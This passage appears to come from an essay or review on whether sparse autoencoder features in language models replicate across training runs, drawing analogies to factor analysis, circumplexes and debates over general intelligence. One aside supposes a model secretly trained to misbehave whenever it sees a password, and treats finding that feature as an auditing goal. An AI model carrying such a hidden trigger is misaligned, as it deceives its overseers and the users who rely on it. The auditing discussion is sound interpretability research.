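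The similarities fell into two groups. Some latents had a close counterpart, while others, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, were paired with latents that had little relation to them. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia block. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would have no match in any of the eight. So latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to return.

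Every orphan could be a real feature if a network had, say, a million features and each run found a different selection of them. In that case, the share of orphans should fall towards zero as researchers add runs. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve levelling off above zero fitted their results significantly better than one that fell to zero. This is some evidence against the idea that all runs draw from one large set of features, though nine runs is a small sample for predicting where the curve ends.

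Many orphans were easy to understand. One was active for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model used that description to predict its activity with a score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples for their contrast, and latents shared by more runs had better descriptions on average. Still, a single run evidently misses some latents that people can understand, so its dictionary is incomplete as well as not unique.

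Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, and the seed comparison by Peng and colleagues is consistent with this. But the effect of size varies. Gerasimov and colleagues found that when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of latents that almost never return fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

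### Latents that return and latents that do not

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent whose direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but there were clusters at both extremes. Roughly half of the latents were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, while 8 to 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%.

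Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and they usually responded to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro". Stable latents more often responded to phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" or words related to peace. The difference was so consistent that GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group from its description alone 88% of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the stable and unstable latents matter by setting some of each to zero. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction, and GPT-2 predicted the next word only slightly worse when given the altered reconstruction. Removing the stable latents made both much worse. So a researcher who wants to account for most of what the layer does can largely rely on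 the latents that return. However, these results are averages over ordinary text, and a latent that is active on one input in a million could be essential for that input without noticeably changing the average.

The directions of the unstable latents were spread over fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the main dimensions for one run's unstable latents described the unstable latents of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the unstable latents in different runs cover the same region of the space but divide it differently.

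They showed how this could happen with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the three lines on a page, other directions in the same plane could reconstruct the data about as well. (A feature that forms a curve can also leave a choice between several sets of directions.)

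The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the evidence from the artificial case. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, GPT-2's unstable latents were spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, against about 620 for the stable ones. A region covering more than half of the space is much less specific than a plane in 32 dimensions, so it is less surprising that different runs agree on it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

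### Why the headline figures differ

Shares of 30% and 42% seem to conflict with an average of 75%, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where they trained the SAEs | Mainly feedforward blocks | Residual stream of GPT-2 |
| Latents | 32,768 (Pythia) or 131,000 (Llama) | 16,384 |
| Amount of text | 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Pythia | 1 billion tokens |
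| What must match | Encoder weights and direction, with the same partner | Direction only |
| Headline figure | 42% and 30% of latents shared by two runs | Average latent reappears in 75% of runs |

The matching rule can greatly change how many latents count as returning. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied a loose and a strict rule to the same SAEs, which they had trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of the latents had a counterpart with a similar direction, but only 1.7% also met the strict rule's requirements for the encoder and the partner. The gap was probably smaller in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, where encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated.

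The smaller dictionaries in the GPT-2 experiment probably also raised its figure. The experiment used less text, which should have lowered the figure, since longer training increases agreement. The use of the residual stream doesn't explain the higher figure either, because Paulo and Belrose found less agreement there than in GPT-2's feedforward blocks. A percentage of shared latents therefore means little unless researchers also report the matching rule and the dictionary size.

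### Methods that raise agreement

Runs may disagree because they have seen too little text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with SAEs trained on 500 million. As the data increased, the share of latents that met the strict rule rose from 2% to 17% and then 29% in SAEs that fix the average number of active latents, and from 28% to 41% and then 47% in SAEs with a sparsity penalty. By 25 million vectors, the SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as those from the largest run, though most of their latents did not yet meet the strict rule.

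These percentages may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the two latents have the same position in their dictionaries. With tens of thousands of latents, this is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights.

More text does not seem to remove the disagreement entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. This fits a theorem by Ghosh and colleagues that runs must agree in the limit of unlimited data if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions have the same features. More data can correct errors due to a small sample, but runs can still learn different dictionaries if those dictionaries fit equally well.

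The design of the SAE has a large effect. Gerasimov and colleagues got these results for one layer of GPT-2, with a similar number of active latents in each case.

| Design | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| A learned threshold for each latent | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
| Only the 64 largest activations | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |

The design with the most stable latents is also the least accurate. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more agreement between training runs with a sparsity penalty than with a fixed number of active latents. But Brzozowski and Chung point out that another group reported the opposite, and that the studies may have differed in how many latents never activated.

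Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. In SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of working latents that met the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents stopped working. In one setting, all 16,384 latents worked without the penalty and only 1,699 worked with it. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps largely by selecting a smaller dictionary, but they did not test it against an SAE that was small from the start.

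*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes a stronger constraint, in which every direction must be a weighted average of cluster centres taken from the data, or close to one in a relaxed version. On the vision model DINOv2, ordinary SAEs that keep only the largest activations had an average similarity of about 0.5 between runs, and the constrained ones were more similar. Brzozowski and Chung objected that the constrained runs had all started from the same cluster centres. The runs' dictionaries were therefore identical before training, so their final agreement did not show that training had made them similar.

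Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, meaning that two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, meaning that they start apart and converge. They repeated the comparison on Pythia-160M with random starting points. After 50 million tokens, the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.83 for ordinary SAEs and about 0.65 with the constraint, so the constraint had slowed convergence in that setting. In *Aligned Training* (2026), they instead tie each latent's encoder weights to its direction and report better agreement between runs that start apart.

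Gerasimov and colleagues combined runs by pooling the latents of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and building a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. This is useful for building a dependable dictionary, but the dictionary's stability is not further evidence for its latents, because the researchers selected them for being stable.

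### When agreement is evidence

A method can be perfectly repeatable without finding the right units. Principal components analysis, for example, always gives the same components for the same data, up to sign, unless two of them have equal variance. So anyone who repeated Tom Swift's steps on his 63 boxes would also have found "compactness". Barez and colleagues call the method stable but doubt that it suits network activations, because it forces directions to be at right angles even when the underlying features overlap. In a benchmark they cite, it detected concepts less well than most other methods, including SAEs.

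Agreement between runs is evidence about the network only if the runs would disagree when there was nothing real to find. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stability disappeared, although language models could still describe many of the latents accurately. So the SAE's design alone does not explain the stable latents in the trained GPT-2. This is the best reason to take those latents seriously, and an advantage of stability over description scores.

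But a stable latent isn't necessarily atomic. If an SAE for the coloured shapes could activate only one latent at a time, every successful run would learn a "red circle" latent, whatever its seed, even if the network handled colour and shape separately.

Disagreement between training runs also doesn't prove that a network has no canonical set of features. The network could have one that current training methods usually miss, just as most SAE designs missed the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

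Psychologists test whether a factor replicates by looking for it in new samples of people and, for personality, in new languages. Retraining an SAE with only a new seed is like rerunning the same analysis on the same test scores, which they would not count as a replication. The SAE equivalents of new samples and new languages each rule out a different explanation for why a latent returns.

| What changes | What agreement rules out | What could still explain it |
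|---|---|---|
| Seed | An accident of the starting weights | The method, or the text used for training |
| Text | A peculiarity of one collection of text | The method |
| SAE design | A peculiarity of one design | Assumptions that the designs share, such as sparsity |
| Network | A peculiarity of one network | Similar training text, or the method |

Training SAEs on different text, as in the tests of the atomic theory, is the closest equivalent of testing new people. A missing match between these SAEs is harder to interpret than one between seeds, because an SAE trained only on legal documents is unlikely to learn a latent for cooking, even if the network has such a feature.

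Psychometricians also distinguish degrees of agreement, which they call levels of measurement invariance. They check whether the same tests load on the same factors in two groups, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether people with the same factor score have the same expected test scores in both groups. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 in each of two countries, but a poor translation lowers everyone's score in one of them by 0.3. The loadings are equal, but someone comparing average scores would wrongly conclude that people in that country have less verbal ability.

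For SAEs, a match between directions corresponds only to similar loadings. Even the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose ignores the thresholds at which latents become active. Two latents could have the same encoder weights and direction but different thresholds, and the one with the higher threshold would miss some inputs that activate the other. Someone who uses the latents to monitor a model would then get different warnings from two SAEs that match perfectly under this rule. Matched latents can also differ in their effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, found that removing a latent had nearly the same effect on vision models as removing its partner for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting, though these pairs included poor matches.

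Comparing two networks requires a different kind of matching, because each network has its own axes and a direction in one has no meaning in the other. Researchers can run both networks on the same inputs and match units that are active together. Li describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which some units matched a single unit in the other network and others matched only as groups.

Two networks may share latents because of their inputs rather than what they have learned. Even networks with random weights would probably share many latents for single words, so any comparison between trained networks needs random ones as a baseline. A feature can also be real without appearing in any other network. If someone secretly trained a model to misbehave whenever it saw a certain password, an auditor would want to find the feature for that password, even though no other model has it.

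## When the unit is a subspace or a curve

GPT-2's unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they seemed to cover the same region of activation space. Some researchers infer that single directions were the wrong things to compare. They think a network's natural units include planes, curves and surfaces, which each training run divides differently.

### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and another language model, Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. In an idealised version, each day has an angle θ, a multiple of about 51 degrees, and adds

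h = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

to the activation vector. Here u and v are directions of length 1 at right angles. One number, the angle, is enough to locate a day on the circle, but the circle lies in a plane, which has two dimensions.

The data determine the plane and the seven points in it, but not u and v. If we turn both axes by some angle and subtract that angle from every θ, h stays the same. The methods used to find axes for factors don't help here. At every rotation, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and, once scaled to variance 1, each has an average fourth power of 1.5, so varimax scores all rotations equally. No rotation makes the coordinates independent either, because their squares always add up to 1.

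Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might form a reducible feature, because a place's latitude could be nearly independent of its longitude. Real data meet these conditions only roughly, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how irreducible they were. The group for days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

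### How many latents cover a circle

An SAE has to build the circle from directions whose activations are never negative. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reach every point, and so can any larger number of evenly spaced ones. The table assumes exact reconstruction of inputs spread evenly around a circle of radius 1.

| Latents | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
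| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

Adding latents lowers the sparsity penalty, but each additional latent lowers it by less. Rotating all the latents together does not change the loss, so the loss does not determine a unique placement.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and found that it could take up dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. This could make a dictionary less complete, because latents used to refine a common circle are not available for rare features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They could not determine whether real SAEs behave this way. When the distance from the centre also varied, their SAEs did not divide up the shape, and the loss levelled off early.

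Unlike an evenly filled circle, the days of the week are only seven points. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, reconstruct every day with a single activation of 1, and rotating them would raise the penalty. With only four latents, rotating the set changes the average penalty by less than 1%. So the latents for days are arbitrary only if the dictionary has fewer than seven of them or the network also uses points between the days.

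### Capture, tiling and dilution

A manifold is a smooth curve or surface. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear hypothesis to what they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

Each term is a point on one manifold, and only a few of the network's manifolds contribute for any given input. If every manifold is a ray, meaning a single direction with a varying strength, the mixture reduces to the linear hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a working model and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

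An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error. The group can have no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is two for a circle, three for a sphere and four for the version of a torus (the surface of a ring) used here.

They prove that capture follows if some k directions in the dictionary span the manifold's k dimensions, the reconstruction error is small, and every pair of directions in the whole dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with a search algorithm.

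For a circle, the limit on similarity is 1/3. Any three directions in one plane include a pair with a similarity of at least 0.5, so the condition allows at most two latents in the circle's plane. The condition therefore assumes that the circle isn't divided among many latents, and can't be used to predict when training will avoid dividing it. Capture doesn't determine the axes either, since any two directions in the plane between 71 and 109 degrees apart would work.

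The alternative to capture is tiling, in which different latents cover different parts of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch and few are active together. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

The first test used artificial data with 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, four of them present in each input. The capture score was highest with about four active latents. That is about one per manifold, but a circle needs two, so the score probably gives credit for partial capture. The 48 manifolds needed only about 126 dimensions in total, so the data did not involve superposition by the paper's own definition.

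They then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and examined nine concepts, including days, years, colours and temperature. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions that the manifold occupied, which suggests dilution. For the concept of years, most SAEs had some latents that were active for years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

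### Whether the points between days mean anything

Bhalla and colleagues also steered Llama along these manifolds. They divided each concept's range into five to ten bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved one prompt's activations in small steps from one average to the next. The next-word probabilities changed smoothly, for example from "Wednesday" to "Thursday". This shows that the positions affect the output. It is weaker evidence for a continuous curve, because the path passed through every bin's average, and small steps between any two points tend to change probabilities gradually.

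*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the arcs between days directly, mainly in the same model. Moving activations around the circle at layer 28, near the output, changed behaviour smoothly. At layer 2, behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

They also looked for what the arcs might represent. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, which suggested that the angle represents the time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees and "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours. Expressions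 of doubt between two days mostly moved activations towards the centre, and ordinary web text did not fill the arcs either.

Seven separate states therefore describe the days of the week better than a continuous ring does, and seven directions might be the right units after all. Gupta and colleagues caution that days are themselves discrete. Colour and temperature vary continuously, so the result could be different for them.

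The network also need not calculate with the circle. Engels and colleagues could change a model's answer to questions such as "two days from Monday" by setting a new position on the circle and replacing the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the questions. They concluded that the circle was the basic unit of the calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different procedure in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 into February. The two findings are compatible if the circle stores which day or month the question mentions and other features compute the sum.

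### Finding the latents that belong together

If a concept is spread over many latents, researchers have to find which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine similarity. This can work when latents tile a circle. For example, seven latents that each point at a day of the week have a similarity of 0.62 to their neighbours, so they can be linked in a chain. The method fails when two latents capture the circle together, because they may be at right angles and so have a similarity of zero.

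Bhalla and colleagues use joint activity instead. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after controlling for all the others. Captured manifolds should give positive couplings, because their latents are active together. Shattered manifolds should give negative couplings, because their latents exclude one another. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Strong couplings of either sign therefore suggest that the latents belong to the same group.

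Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and a simpler measure of joint activation separated the three groups best, while cosine similarity failed to separate them. With this method they also found a group they had not looked for, concerning uncertainty in scientific measurements. But latents for French and Chinese text would also exclude each other without lying on any curve, so the researchers also check that a group's activations have few dimensions. They call the whole procedure a workaround.

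### Whether manifolds explain unstable latents

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could account for latents that do not return in a new training run. Their argument has four premises:

1. Networks represent many concepts as curves or surfaces.
2. SAEs tile these manifolds instead of capturing them.
3. Many tilings have nearly the same loss.
4. Runs with different seeds end up with different tilings.

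The nine concepts in Llama support the first two premises. However, Bhalla and colleagues list four of the nine as lines, and a straight line would need only one direction. The third premise holds for an even circle but not for seven separate days that each have their own latent. The fourth is plausible wherever the third holds.

If this were the main cause, unstable latents should mostly concern things that vary continuously, such as dates, quantities and colours. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that they mainly concerned fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Spellings might also form some kind of surface, but nobody has shown that they do.

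The explanation also doesn't predict the large effect of SAE design. A sparsity penalty lets latents rotate around an even circle, yet SAEs with that penalty had almost no unstable latents. In the other design, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%. That result does fit the explanation, since Bhalla and colleagues found more dilution when more latents were active.

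Gerasimov and colleagues placed artificial features in one plane as ordinary directions, not as a curve. Latents can therefore be unstable because features crowd into a subspace, even if the network has no curved features. To test the explanation properly, researchers could measure whether latents that cover known manifolds return less often than other latents of similar frequency.

### Personality traits on a circle

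Psychologists call a set of variables arranged on a circle a circumplex. In 1957, Timothy Leary proposed that the traits most relevant to social behaviour are evenly spaced around a circumplex, with dominance as the vertical axis and nurturance as the horizontal (Gaines, Panter and colleagues, 1997).

Suppose eight traits are spaced 45 degrees apart around a circle, and the trait at angle θ has loadings of 0.8 cos θ and 0.8 sin θ on two uncorrelated factors. The correlation between two traits is then 0.64 times the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.45 for neighbours, 0 for traits at right angles and −0.64 for opposites. These correlations do not depend on where the axes are. Thurstone's simple structure does not determine the axes either, because some traits always lie between them, and neither does varimax, because its criterion has the same value at every rotation.

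Psychologists use different axes for the same plane. Yik and Russell (2004), in *On the relationship between circumplexes*, describe dominance and love as one rotation of it, and extraversion and agreeableness from the five-factor model as another. The number of segments is also a convention. Yik (2010), in *Affect and interpersonal behaviors*, calls the usual eight "arbitrarily carved". We could say the same of the latents that tile an even circle.

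Whether traits form a circle can be tested. If eight traits are evenly spaced around a circle, 8 pairs are 45 degrees apart, 8 are 90, 8 are 135 and 4 are 180. Every pair at a smaller angle should correlate more highly than every pair at a larger one. *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture* tests the resulting 288 comparisons. In *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, Acton and Revelle (2004) used simulations to test which statistics can detect equal spacing, a constant radius and the absence of a preferred rotation. Elsewhere, they complain that researchers have often relied on an "eyeball test". Plots of activations that look circular should get similar checks, such as Gupta and colleagues' search for activity between the days.

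A network differs from a circumplex in two ways. In a circumplex, the traits lie on the circle and people can be anywhere in the plane, whereas in a network the inputs lie on the circle. A network can also give an axis a special role that no correlation would reveal. If a later layer responded only to whether a day falls at the weekend, it would read one direction in the plane, and researchers would have a reason to prefer that axis.

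### Whether the manifolds are unique

A circle without preferred axes is evidence that its own plane has no canonical directions, but it is not evidence about features elsewhere in the network. Claiming that the network has canonical planes or curves requires separate evidence that different analyses find the same set of manifolds.

The coloured shapes show how it could be true. The two six-latent dictionaries had different directions for red because the second adds the same constant to every colour and subtracts it from every shape. The difference between "red" and "green" is still (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) in both, and the three colours form the same triangle in a different place. A researcher could therefore say exactly how to turn red into green without being able to say which direction means red.

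That reasoning starts with colour and shape as the two concepts, and choosing concepts brings back the problem of atomicity. In Llama, colours lie on a curved surface on which both hue and lightness vary. We could treat this surface as one manifold or look for a circle of hues and a line of lightness. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, the number of units depends on whether hue and lightness are independent in the data, so a different sample of colours could change it. Bhalla and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle this, because it starts from a given manifold.

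They report that different SAE designs agree much better on the arrangement of points along a known manifold than on individual latents. But they also point out that any SAE that reconstructs the points accurately has to preserve their arrangement. This agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the manifold is a unit of the network.

Another approach is to build manifolds into the method. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents whose activation is a sum of squares. For a circle, a latent can compute

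z = (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)²

which is the squared distance from the centre of the plane. Turning v₁ and v₂ within the plane leaves z unchanged, so the latent represents the plane without choosing axes. The value of z is the same for every day, so we need the position in the plane to tell Monday from Tuesday. The method also cannot distinguish a vector from its negative.

Dooms and colleagues found that in Qwen 3.5, a small language model, latents that combined several directions reconstructed the data better than latents with one direction each. They then compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by 15 to 50%, while the subspaces that the whole dictionaries covered agreed by more than 90% when sparsity was similar.

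The higher figure compares the whole space that two dictionaries represent, so it could be high even if they divided that space into quite different planes. The latents that combined directions, which are meant to represent manifolds, varied especially strongly. So far, building manifolds into the method has not produced a reproducible list of them. A more direct test would match the planes of individual latents across seeds, as researchers already do with directions.

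## When a statistical component is taken for a real thing

Researchers name the directions, planes or curves that a method finds, and soon write as if these cause the model's behavior. For example, they call a latent that responds to texts about the Golden Gate Bridge "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", then write that it "makes" the model mention San Francisco. Reification means treating a product of analysis as a thing that exists and causes what we observe. It involves four steps that are easy to mistake for one.

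| Step | General intelligence | An SAE latent |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a component | One factor reproduces the correlations between tests | One direction helps to rebuild the activation vectors |
| Name it | "General intelligence" | "Golden Gate Bridge" |
| Treat it as one thing | Everyone has some amount of a single quantity | The network has a single feature for the bridge |
| Call it a cause | Ann solved the puzzle because she is intelligent | The model mentioned San Francisco because the feature was active |

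A good fit supports only the extraction, but the other steps can still be right. Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors from the proportions of pea plants with different traits, and biologists later found genes that behaved much as he had supposed. They needed other evidence to show this, such as observations of chromosomes under the microscope.

Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, quotes the psychologist B. F. Skinner's warning that anyone who turns the adjective "able" into the noun "ability" is "in trouble". "Ann is able to solve puzzles" describes what she does. Saying instead that she has an ability invites people to ask how much of it she has and where in her brain it is, even though the noun seems to add nothing.

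### Three mechanisms behind the same correlations

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Spearman attributed this to *g*, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists suggested that *g* was processing speed, working memory or brain size. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues point out that no account of *g* has been generally accepted.

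The correlations may not need a single cause. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised this as early as 1914. Thomson supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests then correlate because their selections overlap.

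We can use this to reproduce the correlations between the vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle tests from the first section, which had loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. We also add a memory test with a loading of 0.6. Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, the strength of each bond varies between people independently of the others, and a test score is the sum of the strengths of the bonds the test uses. Vocabulary uses 81% of the bonds, arithmetic 64%, puzzles 49% and memory 36%.

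Vocabulary therefore uses 8,100 bonds and arithmetic 6,400. If the selections are random, we expect the two tests to share 81% of the 6,400, which is 5,184. Their correlation is

5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 0.72

| Pair of tests | Shared bonds | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 5,184 | 0.72 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 3,969 | 0.63 |
| Vocabulary and memory | 2,916 | 0.54 |
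| Arithmetic and puzzles | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| Arithmetic and memory | 2,304 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles and memory | 1,764 | 0.42 |

A single factor would give exactly these correlations. They also pass the test that Spearman used to detect *g*. With one factor, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so if we split four tests into two pairs and multiply the pairs' correlations, we get the same product however we pair the tests. Here 0.72 × 0.42 and 0.63 × 0.48 are both 0.30. (With only 100 bonds, chance differences in the overlap would typically shift the first correlation by about 0.03, so the match would be approximate.) *Measuring mental capacity*, a 2013 comparison, concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

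Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson only cut general ability into pieces. Any test can draw on any bond, so each bond is already a small general ability, and the shares Thomson assumed are just the squared loadings. The arithmetic supports this, since a person's total bond strength correlates 0.9 with vocabulary, and holding that total constant removes all correlation between the tests, so the total meets the requirements for *g*.

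But the total is not one thing in the way that Spearman's mental energy would be. Ann and Ben could have the same total even if Ann were strong in one half of the bonds and weak in the other, and Ben the reverse. Nothing in Ann's mind would need to resemble anything in Ben's. Tredoux also complains that Thomson never explained how a mind would recruit the right bonds for a task. That is a fair criticism of bonds as a theory of thinking, but Thomson didn't need such a theory to show that the correlations could arise without a single cause.

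There is also some evidence against bonds. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of *g*, pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, even though they should use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should share many bonds, but they correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also impair one specific skill, whereas losing shared bonds should impair many. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues doubted whether all of these findings are robust.

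Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed a third mechanism, in which abilities help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. They borrowed their equation from models of species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

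Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. When growth stops, each ability equals its own limit plus the help from the others:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits were independent, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely to have a high limit for language. When they set every M to zero, the final abilities were uncorrelated. When they set every M to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted well. They got almost the same result by setting M back to zero and making the limits correlate at 0.5, as they would if the limits depended on a shared cause.

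We can see why by solving the 16 equations for M = 0.05:

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

Every ability contains a share of the same sum, so any two abilities have a correlation of 0.51. As with the bonds, two people can reach the same sum in different ways, one through exceptional memory and the other through exceptional language.

More test scores of the same kind would not help distinguish these mechanisms, but experiments and evidence from child development might. In the simulated example, raising the limit for one ability by 1 would raise that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. If *g* were a single cause, improving one ability without changing *g* would not affect the others. Critics argue that mutual help should make the correlations grow during childhood, whereas *g* appears stable from age three. Van der Maas and a colleague have disputed the premise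 of this criticism.

### Gould's charge and the replies

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known accusation of reification in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He argued that Spearman and Cyril Burt had turned a mathematical axis into a thing in the head, which people could then use to rank one another. His technical argument was that factors can be rotated. Thurstone's rotation towards clusters of tests made *g* disappear without losing any information, so Gould questioned whether *g* could be an entity if it appears in only one of many equivalent descriptions.

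In his 1995 review, *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, Carroll replied to Gould that Thurstone himself came to accept *g* as a second-order factor behind his verbal, numerical and spatial factors. Gould had called this second-order *g* weak, but Carroll estimated that it typically accounts for about half of the variance that a cognitive test shares with other tests.

Carroll said that factor analysts do not regard factors as physical things. He described a factor as a source of variance, and the claim that it is a cause as a hypothesis for later research to confirm or reject. Jensen had made a similar defence in 1982, when he compared *g* to constructs such as gravitation and the gene, which scientists also posited to explain what they observed.

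Gould's argument from rotation therefore fails to show that *g* is an illusion, because a general factor can return at the second level. But his critics defend a much weaker claim than the one he attacked. If the causal claim is only a hypothesis, the correlations have not established it, and Gould was right to ask for other evidence. Carroll also argued that because factor analysis can recover a general factor from correlations constructed to contain one, finding one in real data is a reason to think it is there. However, the same procedure would also find a general factor in the correlations from Thomson's bonds.

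Carroll added that *g* depends somewhat on the choice of tests, since a largely verbal set gives a *g* that leans towards verbal ability. He also said that some psychologists consider *g* a composite of several traits. Jensen sometimes took this view. Van der Maas and colleagues noted in 2006 that when Jensen discussed whether *g* is a single thing, he used arguments much like those of the bonds model, which he had rejected.

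### Realism, constructivism and operationalism

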